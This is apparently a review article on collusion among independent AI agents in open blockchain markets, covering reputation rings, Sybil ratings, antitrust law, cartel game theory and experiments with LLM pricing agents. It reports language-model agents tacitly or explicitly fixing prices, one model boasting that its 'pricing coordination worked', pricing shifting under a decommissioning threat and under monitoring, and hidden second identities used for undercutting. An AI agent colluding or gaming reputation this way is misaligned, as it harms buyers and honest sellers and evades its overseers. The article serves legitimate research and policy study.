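# Collusion among independent AI agents in open markets, and reputation systems that weight endorsements by diversity

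## Open agent markets and how reputation works in them

Independent AI agents, meaning agents with different owners, collude when they coordinate in a way that benefits them at the expense of others in the same market. This has become a practical problem because such agents now buy services from strangers in markets that anyone can join. Buyers in these markets rely on reputation systems, which turn records of past dealings into scores. Colluders can manipulate these scores as well as prices. One proposed defence is to weight endorsements by their diversity, so that endorsements from many closely linked sources count for less than endorsements from unconnected ones.

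An agent here is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that acts in a market for its owner, a person or firm called its principal. Agents are independent when they serve different principals and have separate payoffs, even if they run on the same model, so two rival shops that rent the same model from the same company still have independent agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) liken the instructions behind an AI agent to an incomplete contract. No one can spell out every case in advance, so no one can be sure what the agent is optimising. An agent told to earn as much as it can might therefore coordinate with rivals even though its principal never asked it to.

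An open market is one that anyone can enter under a new identity without a gatekeeper's approval. An identity is the lasting label by which others recognise a participant, such as an account name or a blockchain address. A shopping platform that vets its sellers is not open in this sense, even if it has millions of them.

### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose a small importer's agent needs a customs form translated from Vietnamese and has never bought a translation. Two systems already in use cover most of what it has to do. The first, *ERC-8004*, is a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can write to for a fee. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. The second, x402, handles payment inside an ordinary web request.

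The importer's agent starts with the Identity Registry. Each seller has a numbered entry there, which points to a registration file stored elsewhere. The file names the agent, describes its work and lists the addresses where other software can reach it. The seller supplies all of this information itself. According to a draft of the standard on Ethereum's site, the registry can tie a file to an agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised service works or is harmless.

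Say the search turns up four translators. To compare them the agent turns to the Reputation Registry, which holds endorsements. An endorsement is any record that raises another agent's reputation: a rating, a review, or a completed paid job. (The registry accepts bad ratings too.) A reputation score is a number that somebody computes from such records, and ERC-8004 has no official one. The registry does offer a summary function, which returns a plain average:

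$$S_{T,C}(a) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} v_f$$

Here *a* is the agent under review, *C* is the set of raters the reader has decided to count, *T* is the topic of the rating (such as speed or quality), *F* is the set of ratings on *T* by raters in *C*, excluding any they have withdrawn, and *v* is the value of each rating. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the first study of the standard across several blockchains, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's score therefore always reflects a choice made by whoever reads the records. The choice of *C* matters most. A reader who counts every address may rank the four translators very differently from one who counts only addresses it has reason to trust.

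Many readers will use a score that someone else has calculated. Quicknode, a company that sells access to blockchains, runs a public directory of ERC-8004 agents and scores them by its own rules, which others don't have to follow. According to its *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), Quicknode averages only ratings between 0 and 100 under topics it recognises, takes account of how many different addresses have rated an agent, and discounts ratings from wallets with little history.

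The standard also provides for a Validation Registry, which would hold verdicts from independent checkers. A checker might run a job again with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that the seller did the computation it promised. This would be much better evidence than a stranger's rating. But Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of the registry on the main networks up to 13 May 2026, so buyers that spring had little evidence besides ratings.

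Our agent picks a translator and pays through x402. It first requests the translation from the seller's server, which returns the web's long-established status code 402, "Payment Required", with the price and terms. The agent then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to transfer the money, generally in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The buyer pays no network fee itself, and a one-time number stops anyone from using the authorisation twice.

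In the direct form of x402, the money goes straight to the seller, so the buyer signs the payment before seeing any of the translation. In the escrow form, a shared contract holds the money, releases it on success and refunds it if the job fails or expires. This protects the buyer but adds cost. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Anduin* that escrow services with outside evaluators can carry minimums of around a dollar, while the typical x402 payment is one cent.

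After receiving the work, the agent can rate the seller in a single transaction that contains the seller's number, a value, one or two topic labels and an optional link to supporting evidence. According to Quicknode's *Submit feedback for an ERC-8004 agent* (2026), the rating appears within about two seconds on Base, one of the cheaper blockchains, and the seller cannot block it.

The deployed contract lets any address rate any agent, except the agent's registered owner and any operator the owner has approved. A rater does not need to have registered, bought anything or paid anyone. The evidence file has an optional field for proof of payment, but the registry does not check its contents.

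The designers considered a stricter rule. In the draft on Ethereum's site, a seller had to sign a permission for each client before that client could rate it. This would have kept strangers from rating the seller, but it would also have let the seller withhold permission from customers likely to complain. A seller could still have signed permissions for fake clients of its own, and the draft warned that false identities could still inflate reputations.

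### Why strangers need reputation

In the translation example, suppose the price is one cent and an honest translation costs the seller 0.6 cents to produce, leaving a profit of 0.4 cents. A seller that sends back gibberish saves the 0.6 cents. A weekly buyer could punish this by going elsewhere, but a one-time buyer has no such threat, and one cent is too little to go to court over.

Reputation can deter a seller from cheating even when the same buyer won't return, because other buyers can avoid the seller. If a bad rating leads to two lost sales, the seller gains 0.6 cents by cheating but loses 0.8 cents from those sales, so honest work is more profitable. This works only if buyers report what happened, later buyers read the reports, and the seller is still trading under the same name.

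Payment records suggest that one-off dealings are common in these markets. Ramji and colleagues collected data on x402 payments over 157 days and found that 51.1% of buyer–seller pairs had exactly one payment between them. Of 136,646 buyers active in the 90 days to 21 June 2026, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. Some of the others may have carried on under new addresses, which the ledger would not show, but sellers still cannot count on seeing a given address again.

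Human shoppers can also rely on brands, long written reviews and the law. Ramji and colleagues argue that autonomous agents cannot use these efficiently. That may be too pessimistic as models get better at reading and checking what they find, but an agent still seems unlikely to do much research for a one-cent purchase when it can use a reputation score that someone else has already calculated.

### Why identities are cheap

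Open registration lets a new translator set up shop in a minute, but it also lets a seller with a bad record return under a new identity, which is called whitewashing. Registering with ERC-8004 takes a transaction and its fee. A bad rating therefore can't cost a seller more than starting over would. In the example above, the seller stood to lose 0.8 cents in future profit. If a new identity costs 0.1 cents and buyers treat newcomers no worse than anyone else, the seller loses only 0.1 cents, and cheating is profitable again. Buyers can make starting over more expensive by distrusting newcomers, but honest newcomers bear that cost too.

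ERC-8004 identities are also transferable tokens, so their owners can sell them. Ratings are tied to the identity's entry number, and a sale clears the payment address attached to the entry but leaves the ratings in place. The buyer therefore gets the seller's reputation, and a customer who looked only at the score would not know that the identity had a new owner.

Identities are even cheaper for raters, who need only an address with enough funds to cover the fee. One party can create as many addresses as it likes and have them pose as separate customers, which is called a Sybil attack. Getting around the ban on rating oneself this way takes almost no technical skill, because an agent's owner only has to fund a new wallet and rate from it. Xiong and colleagues found signs of this kind of coordination behind more than half of the rating addresses on each blockchain they studied.

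### How large these markets are

By 13 May 2026, the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined had 173,473 registered agents in total. Far fewer agents had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service. The third column below gives their share.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Valid file and a declared service | Ratings | Addresses that rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
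| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 29,444 | 76 |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 122,798 | 3,073 |
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 3,058 | 618 |

That comes to about 12,000 usable entries. Many of the others are placeholders registered in bulk. On Ethereum, batch transactions account for nearly half of all registrations, and the top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of the agents. Some of this is innocent, since a platform may register thousands of identities to give to its users. Still, the total number of registrations is a poor guide to how many independent agents are trading.

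*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, reports that ordinary wallets supply most of the feedback and that agents rarely rate other agents.

There is more activity in payments, though the sums are small. Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, Ramji and colleagues counted 66,073,201 x402 payments across 16 blockchains, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a mean of about nine cents and a median of one cent. The nearest rival system had carried about $270,000. The ledger shows that an address paid by a method designed for machines, but not whether an AI agent made the decision. A simple script that fetches a price feed every minute would look the same.

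These markets are at an early stage, with a lot of traffic but little money. They are useful for studying collusion because outsiders can use the public record to see who paid and rated whom, at least by address.

### Two ways for a coalition to do harm

A coalition is a set of agents that coordinate. It can hurt the rest of the market in two ways, one of which is raising prices. Suppose the four translators are all competent, but each charges three cents for work that competition would price at one. Or suppose they divide the market, so that one takes Vietnamese, another takes Thai, and none bids for the others' customers. The importer's agent compares all four, picks the best and gets a good translation, but overpays. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from laboratory games and real markets that independent pricing algorithms can reach prices above the competitive level.

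Buyers can also collude against sellers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One assistant pays the other to give way. The paper presents this as a sensible way to settle competing preferences, and it often would be. But if the owner was counting on two rival bids, the payment removes the competition and the owner gets less. Such a transfer between members of a coalition is a side payment when the market's rules do not take it into account.

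The other way to collude is to manipulate reputation. In this case the translators charge the competitive price of one cent, but two of them do bad work and have given hundreds of excellent ratings to each other and, through spare wallets, to themselves. A coalition whose members endorse one another in this way is called a ring. The importer's agent pays a fair price for a bad translation, and honest translators with shorter records lose the sale.

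A coalition may well do both. Forged reputation can draw customers to a cartel's members, and because any outside address may rate any agent, a cartel could also post many bad reviews of a seller that undercuts it. But price fixing and forged reputation call for different remedies. A scoring rule that discounts praise from closely linked raters would do nothing about the three-cent price, since the cartel's ratings could all be honest and come from real customers. A regulator that watched for suspiciously similar prices would find nothing odd about the ring, whose members may compete hard on price with everyone, including each other.

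## What counts as collusion

To count as collusion, an arrangement must have five features that the cartel and the ring share: several parties make the decisions, they coordinate, they gain, somebody else loses, and their conduct departs from the market's rules or from competition. This is close to the definition that Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) take from economics in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, in which several actors together deviate from prescribed rules or norms to get an advantage at others' expense.

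The usual definition is narrower. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, gives it as coordination among competitors that harms third parties. That fits the four translators who all charge three cents, but it doesn't fit every ring, since a translator and an image generator can swap false ratings without competing for customers. Colluders can also be on different levels of a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which shopping platforms and their sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of buyers' AI agents.

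### What each part excludes

Each principal with a separate payoff counts as one decision-maker, however many accounts it uses. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an agent, or alter it slightly and relaunch it, at almost no cost. Neither creates a new decision-maker, because the money still goes to the same owner.

Conduct is coordinated if it is worthwhile only if others do their part. A translator that charges 3 cents while its rivals charge 1 cent will sell nothing, so the price makes sense only if the rivals charge 3 cents too. But if prices rise from 1 to 1.2 cents because the company that supplies everyone's model raised its fees, nobody has coordinated, since each translator has to cover the new cost whatever the others do. Coordination can be explicit, where the parties talk or write something down, or tacit, where each watches the others' moves and matches them.

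Collusion must benefit its members, so shared mistakes don't count. If two simple pricing scripts are each set to charge slightly more than the other, they will push the price up until nobody buys, which hurts the sellers as well as the customers.

Conduct must cause others a loss to count as collusion, but the loss alone proves little, because ordinary competition also causes losses. If two translators share a glossary and make fewer errors, their rivals may lose customers. This isn't collusion, because the pair gained by offering buyers something better. A cartel gains by taking away a choice, and a ring gains by taking away a source of accurate information.

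The "rules" must also include norms that the software doesn't enforce. ERC-8004 accepts ratings from raters who have bought nothing, so a collusion ring may never trigger an error. It still breaks the norm that makes ratings useful, which is that raters report their own experience.

The criteria for collusion do not include intent. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that ascribing intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense may be impossible, and *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) notes that tacit collusion could arise without the firms' intention or even awareness. Some agents leave written evidence. In one simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". But a definition that required such a note would miss an agent that did the same thing without writing one.

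### Three things that look like collusion

Suppose 300 addresses have each given one translator a perfect score. If a single person owns all 300, this is a Sybil attack and not collusion, although it misleads customers just as badly. The difference affects which remedy will work. Competition authorities often break cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses, which gives every member a reason to distrust the rest. Idowu and colleagues suggest a version of this for AI agents, but it would be useless against a single owner, who has no accomplices to inform on. An outsider may struggle to tell the two situations apart. If one address paid the fees for all 300 ratings, a single owner is likely, but colluding owners could also pay their fees from a common fund.

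Agents may also behave alike because they run on the same model. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global AI agents market in May 2026 (*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*). Many unrelated buyers will therefore have agents that run on the same model. Shown the same translation, these agents might all give it 95 out of 100 because they share the model's preferences. Each would have given the same rating as the only rater, so the ratings are correlated but not coordinated.

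This becomes less clear when an agent knows it is facing a copy of itself. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) notes that different people may use copies of the same agent to act for them, and considers how two copies would play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by its effects, recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also takes into account what a choice indicates about the rest of the world. An agent that cooperates has reason to think its copy will too, so it expects about 3 points from cooperating and about 1 from defecting.

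If "cooperate" means charging three cents, two sellers' agents that reason evidentially could keep prices high without communicating. This would be coordination, because each would give up an immediate gain in the belief that the other is doing the same. Two copies that ignored each other might also charge identical prices, and would differ from the coordinating agents only in their reasoning.

Useful cooperation is the hardest of the three to separate from collusion, because the parties do coordinate. Ten small importers might pool their translation orders to get a bulk discount. The translator earns less per page, but it can turn them down and sell to someone else. If the ten were the only buyers of Vietnamese translation and agreed never to pay more than 0.6 cents, the bare cost of the work, they would be a buyers' cartel. Sellers that agree on a common payment standard make buying easier,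 but they are colluding if they use the same meeting to agree on prices. Two firms that trade every week and rate each other highly may just be happy with the service. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem, and warn that harsh penalties for coordination could make agents too cautious to cooperate when it would be useful.

### Four hard cases

Two rival translation firms use pricing agents that run on the same model, and both settle on three cents. Each owner chose an agent and told it to make money, but no person chose the price. Buyers overpay by two cents per translation. An observer can see the prices and might find out that the agents share a model, but neither fact explains why the agents don't undercut each other. They may be colluding tacitly, or they may just be bad at pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion or Algorithmic Confusion?*, a literature review published on PYMNTS,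 reports that high prices in studies of pricing algorithms often come from limits in the algorithms' design.

Someone with access to the agents could fix the rival's price at three cents, tell the agent that the price will never change, and see what it does. If the agent now undercuts, it had been holding its price up because of how it expected the rival to behave, which is collusion. If it stays at three cents, it is passing up profit it could easily make and is probably just mistaken. Market data can offer only hints. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in areas with just two competitors. Margins rose where both had started using pricing software, but not where only one had. This suggests that interaction between the programs mattered, and that the software wasn't simply set to charge more.

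Ten real traders, whose ratings are decided by ten different owners, might truthfully praise one another and nobody else. If they deal only with each other, their ratings are a fair record of repeat trade and nobody has colluded. But suppose all ten have also bought from an eleventh trader, liked its work just as much, and kept quiet about it on the understanding that the others would too. Each of the ten can now have nine true ratings, while the eleventh has none. The eleventh loses sales, and some buyers miss a seller that would have suited them better. This is collusion even though every rating is true, because the silence makes the public record misleading and would achieve little if only one trader kept quiet.

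The ratings alone would show the same closed group in both versions, but payment records would help tell them apart. Most buyers never rate anyone, so a few unrated purchases are not evidence of collusion, but it would be suspicious if the ten rated nearly every purchase they made within the group and none they made outside it.

A single false endorsement can also be collusion. Suppose an established provider with hundreds of satisfied customers is paid to praise a translator it has never used. Both choose to take part and both gain, while the translator's future customers and honest rivals lose. If the provider had invented the praise unasked and unpaid, it would have lied but not colluded. An observer would see one good rating from a reputable source with no earlier link to the translator, which is also what an honest independent endorsement looks like. The payment might be off the ledger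 or look like an ordinary purchase, and the deal itself may leave no evidence. *When Two AI Agents Talk*, an article on PYMNTS, says that agents bargaining over, for example, the last seat on a flight can reach a cartel-like outcome through private exchanges that nobody records.

The last case is two agents with different owners that follow the same third-party adviser. If the adviser tests translators and tells both agents which is best, the agents will make the same choice, and only the translators that did badly in the test are worse off. But if the adviser collects both firms' private sales data and tells each to charge three cents, and each follows the advice because it knows that the other will, buyers lose as they would with any cartel. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) compares this arrangement to a wheel, with the vendor's algorithm as the hub and the competitors' algorithms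 as the spokes. The firms are still separate decision-makers rather than under common control, because each keeps its own profits and can stop following the advice.

A US lawsuit shows what evidence such an arrangement might leave. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), hotel guests accuse a group of Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through the pricing software Rainmaker. According to the complaint, each hotel continuously supplied its private prices and occupancy figures, and the software used the pooled data to recommend rates several times a day. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations and needed special permission to override one. The guests say the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. An outsider could have seen the prices and occupancy in published statistics, but not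 the data feeds or the override rules. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

### Why antitrust law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers every "contract, combination" or "conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade, and courts read all three words as requiring an agreement. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains that similar prices alone do not prove an agreement, because rivals may arrive at them independently. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances. The first two are weaker evidence when there are only a few sellers, because each seller can see that a price cut would start a price war and may keep its prices up for that reason alone.

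This doesn't fit the two translators at three cents well. Their agents sent no messages and shared no data, so the prices are the only evidence to show a court. It is also unclear whose agreement a court should look for. *Who Leads and Who Collects* lists as an open question how to assign liability when no human intended to collude.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it is difficult and unstable among people, and that it may not be among AI agents. The paper also presents the opposing arguments that experiments use simplified markets and may overstate how well collusion would survive among many firms or in changing conditions, and that conduct that is lawful for people should arguably remain lawful when software does it. A court can also hardly order a seller to ignore prices that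 its rivals publish. The urgency of the problem depends on how often agents collude in real markets, which nobody knows. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), firms began using language models to set prices too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

The law can reach shared advisers more easily. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reinstated the Atlantic City case. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) that this was the first time a federal appeals court had let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing past a motion to dismiss. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about Las Vegas hotels and the same software company. The Supreme Court declined to review that case in April 2026.

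A second law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), sees an emerging consensus despite the different results. Claims can survive only if plaintiffs allege that competitors supplied sensitive non-public data and the software pooled it to make recommendations. By that test, two firms that rent the same language model and keep their data separate are probably safe. This is less certain if the supplier trains the model on both firms' private data. *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, a PYMNTS summary of an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, says that courts and regulators may treat training a model on competitors' data differently from using the data to produce recommendations.

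EU law is similar. Lexgo's *Agentic AI the next antitrust frontier* states that parallel conduct alone is not unlawful, although it is hard to separate from illegal price signalling. EU law also covers "concerted practices", meaning coordination without a formal agreement. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* gives the example of *Eturas*, a 2016 ruling on Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking platform. The platform capped the discounts they could offer, and the EU's Court of Justice held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it. Mondaq adds that authorities hold companies responsible for what their automated systems do. A firm therefore can't avoid liability for price fixing by blaming its agent, but two agents that only watch and match each other's public prices may still be within the law.

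Legislators can remove the need to prove an agreement by regulating the software itself. New York has passed a law aimed at algorithmic rent-pricing tools, but an injunction prevents the state from enforcing it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026), the state asked a federal court on 13 October 2026 to lift the injunction.

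## How self-interested agents sustain collusion, and what experiments show

Every member of a price cartel can make more money by cheating on it. If two translators both charge 3 cents, either could drop to 2.9 cents and take all the customers. Courts cannot prevent this, because they do not enforce price-fixing deals, and two agents that have never exchanged a message have no deal anyway. The agents may still keep the price up if each expects that cutting its price would start a price war.

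### When cheating on a cartel pays

Suppose buyers order 100 translations a week and always choose the cheapest seller. A translation costs 0.6 cents to produce. If both translators charge three cents, each sells 50 and makes 120 cents a week. If one drops its price to 2.9 cents, it sells all 100 and makes 230 cents that week. Its rival then cuts its own price, and both end up at the competitive price of one cent, where each makes 20 cents a week from then on.

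Cheating therefore brings in an extra 110 cents once and costs 100 cents in every later week. Which matters more depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one cent earned in the next period. It is lower for an impatient seller, and for one whose market may soon close. Let $\pi^c$ be the profit per period from colluding, $\pi^d$ the profit from undercutting a rival that is still colluding, and $\pi^*$ the profit under competition. Colluding is at least as profitable as cheating if

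$$\frac{\pi^c}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^d + \frac{\delta\,\pi^*}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the value of colluding forever. The right side is one period of cheating followed by competition forever. Solving for δ gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^d-\pi^c}{\pi^d-\pi^*}$$

For the translators this is (230 − 120) / (230 − 20), or about 0.52. The condition must hold for every seller, because a single seller that does better by cheating will bring the price down for everyone.

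Larger cartels are harder to sustain because each member earns a smaller share of the profit and can gain more by cheating. If *n* identical sellers split the profit equally, a cheat can capture almost all of it, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero, then collusion is sustainable only when the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

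When the condition holds, no seller gains by leaving an existing collusive arrangement, but the sellers still have to arrive at one. The same reasoning applies to many prices besides three cents. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, warns that average prices hide how many different outcomes pricing programs can reach.

A ring of sellers who swap false ratings is much easier to sustain than a cartel. Suppose two sellers in different trades exchange false ratings every week, and each rating earns its recipient 10 cents of extra profit and costs the giver 0.1 cents in fees. A seller that accepts a rating without giving one saves 0.1 cents that week, but loses 9.9 cents in every later week if its partner stops too. Any discount factor δ above 0.01 is therefore enough to keep it cooperating. The temptation to cheat would be greater if the two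 sellers competed for the same customers, since each rating would then help a rival.

### What changes when the sellers are software

The calculation so far assumes that a rival always notices a price cut. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues add the probability ρ that it does so in any given period:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^d-\pi^c}{\pi^d-\pi^c+\rho\,(\pi^c-\pi^*)}$$

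If the translators always notice (ρ = 1), the threshold is still 0.52. It rises to 0.69 if they notice half the time, and to 0.92 if they notice one time in ten. Secret discounts therefore seriously threaten a cartel.

Agents can check prices far more often than people can. Under x402, rivals can see both quotes and payments, so a discount is hard to hide. But a colluding agent could register a second identity and use it to undercut the agreed price. The others would see a new competitor and might not realise that it belonged to one of them.

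Agents can also punish cheating faster. A shop might need a week to notice a rival's sale and change its own prices, while an agent can respond within a minute, so a cheat gains only a minute of extra sales. In the formula, this makes one period a minute long and brings δ very close to 1. An owner who values money a year from now at 10% less than money today has a δ of about 0.9999998 per minute, and even a thousand sellers need only 0.999 to sustain collusion. Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop agents that reprice this quickly from colluding, unless their instructions make them impatient. For example, an agent told to maximise today's revenue has no reason to avoid a price war tomorrow.

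The formula leaves out new sellers. A three-cent price for work that costs 0.6 cents should attract them, and the cartel must either include each newcomer or lose customers to it. This should make prices harder to fix in open markets, though the distrust of newcomers that guards buyers against whitewashing also protects an established cartel. When identities are easy to create, a market can also look more competitive than it is. If ten sellers belong to two owners, only two parties need to coordinate, and the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.9.

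### Experiments with agents that cannot communicate

Much of this research began in 2020, when Calvano and co-authors found that pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents built on language models also charged more than the competitive price. A later review of that work, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), concludes that the agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation, the mechanism in the formula.

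Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when the agents differ. In their basic experiment, two agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. Both ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before it answers. Each unit cost $1 to supply, and some customers stayed with the more expensive seller. The agents had access to up to 100 past rounds of prices and their own sales and profits, but not to the demand formula, and they could not send messages. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its profit and gave it a discount factor, normally 0.95.

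With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. The researchers ran each version ten times, ending a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row.

| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two agents told to value only present profit | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
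| One patient, one valuing only present profit | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One agent unable to see the other's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One large model, one smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One agent, one fixed trial-and-error program | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
| One agent, one trial-and-error program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
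| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | Never |

The two patient agents settled near $1.80 in all ten runs. Each would make about 47% more profit at that price than at $1.47, according to the experiment's demand formula. No one had told them to collude, and they often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written reasoning.

Making one agent impatient cut the price lift from 22% to 10%. The paper's theoretical model predicts no lift at all, because a seller that cares only about the present will always undercut its rival. But the model allows only two prices, while the agents could choose any. In the run that the paper describes in most detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. The patient agent lost some customers but, by the demand formula, still made more than it would have at $1.47. It could therefore gain from keeping its price up even though its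 rival never cooperated.

Hiding one agent's prices from the other cut the lift to 7%. In the run described, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices chose $1.60 and stayed there. The better-informed agent tried $1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. As the monitoring formula predicts, an agent can't deter price cuts it can't see.

Differences in model size did not help buyers. A 32-billion-parameter agent paired with a 14-billion-parameter one reached a price of $1.78, almost the same as two large agents. The larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and then followed. Keppo and colleagues conclude that such a difference can stabilise collusion by making one agent the leader. Their results are clearer evidence that the difference did not prevent collusion than that it stabilised it, since the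 mixed pair took more than twice as long to settle and its price was no higher.

The larger markets were less competitive than they appear. The researchers compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but more sellers would normally push that price lower. Their demand formula gives about $1.31 for five. In the five-seller markets, the lowest price in the final round averaged $1.51, which is 3% above $1.47 but 15% above $1.31. These agents never settled on a common price, but they hadn't reached the competitive one either. Three sellers charged $2.00, the price that a monopolist owning all three would choose.

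### How much depends on the model and the prompt

The researchers repeated some of these tests, five runs each, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents averaged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, sellers would earn only about 7% more at that price than under competition, so the agents seem to have raised their prices too far rather than acted as a skilful cartel. Making one agent impatient lowered the average to $2.00, and hiding one agent's prices lowered it to $2.09. Variety again reduced the price, but both averages were still above the monopoly price.

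When two patient GPT-5-mini agents were told not to collude, they charged $1.04, barely above cost. By contrast, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, by Riemer and colleagues, reports that prompts discouraging collusion either made little difference to agents based on DeepSeek-R1 or pushed their prices up towards the monopoly level. The results may differ because the models do. GPT-5-mini may take such instructions to extremes, since it also charged about $1.05 when told to value only present profit, although $1.47 would have earned it roughly ten times as much. Either way, the owner of a pricing agent has little reason to add an instruction that removes nearly all its profit, and an outsider could hardly check whether the owner had added it.

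Other details of the set-up also matter. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices in markets made up only of language-model agents ranged from nearly the monopoly level to the competitive level, depending on the configuration. In some configurations that ended at the competitive price, agents could see their rivals' prices but got only a summary of past ones. This seems at odds with the theory, in which seeing a rival's price helps to sustain collusion. A possible explanation is that a summary hides the order of events, so an agent can't tell that a rival's price cut was a response to its own.

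The same study also suggests that variety may not always protect buyers. Its language-model agents kept prices well above cost even when they faced simple programs that undercut them, because the agents posted a high price and the programs followed it. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a trial-and-error program didn't follow, and the price stayed near the competitive level. Whether a mixed market resists collusion therefore depends on how the other sellers respond when one raises its price. A program that always charges slightly less than its highest-priced rival helps keep the price up, even though it may look competitive.

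### When agents can talk

Agents that can send messages can propose a price instead of waiting for rivals to infer one. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, in a simulated metals market for 30 rounds. Each seller could supply one lot per round at a cost of $80, and each buyer valued a lot at $100, which made $90 the competitive price. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the price of each trade halfway between the two.

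The researchers ran ten sessions in which the sellers, all using GPT-4.1, could message one another and ten in which they couldn't. With messages, asking prices stayed above $90 and became more alike over time. The effect on trade prices was smaller: they averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The sellers that could message one another made less money, about $451 in total against $613, although those intervals overlap too. If all five sellers had traded at $90 in every round, they would have made $1,500. Both groups missed out on most of this by holding out for prices that buyers refused, so messaging seems to have helped the sellers agree on a price but not choose a profitable one.

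Pressure from the agents' own company had a larger effect. In one version of the prompt, the company's chief executive threatened to decommission the agent if it did not maintain healthy margins. Trades then averaged $96.26, although total profit was only $378. A warning that a monitor was reading the messages lowered prices on its own, but made almost no difference when combined with the chief executive's threat.

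Mixing models had no clear effect. A group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers traded at an average of $89.37, compared with $91.44 for an all-GPT group and $88.63 for an all-Claude group. The mixed group made the highest profit of the three, though again the intervals overlap. Differences in model are therefore a weaker form of variety than differences in time horizon or data.

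*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar simulation with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents could send one another private messages but were not told what to discuss. Sellers built on models from several companies agreed on minimum prices, and some took turns winning the best trade. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored each agent from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 75% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 3 Beta, with o3 at 51%.

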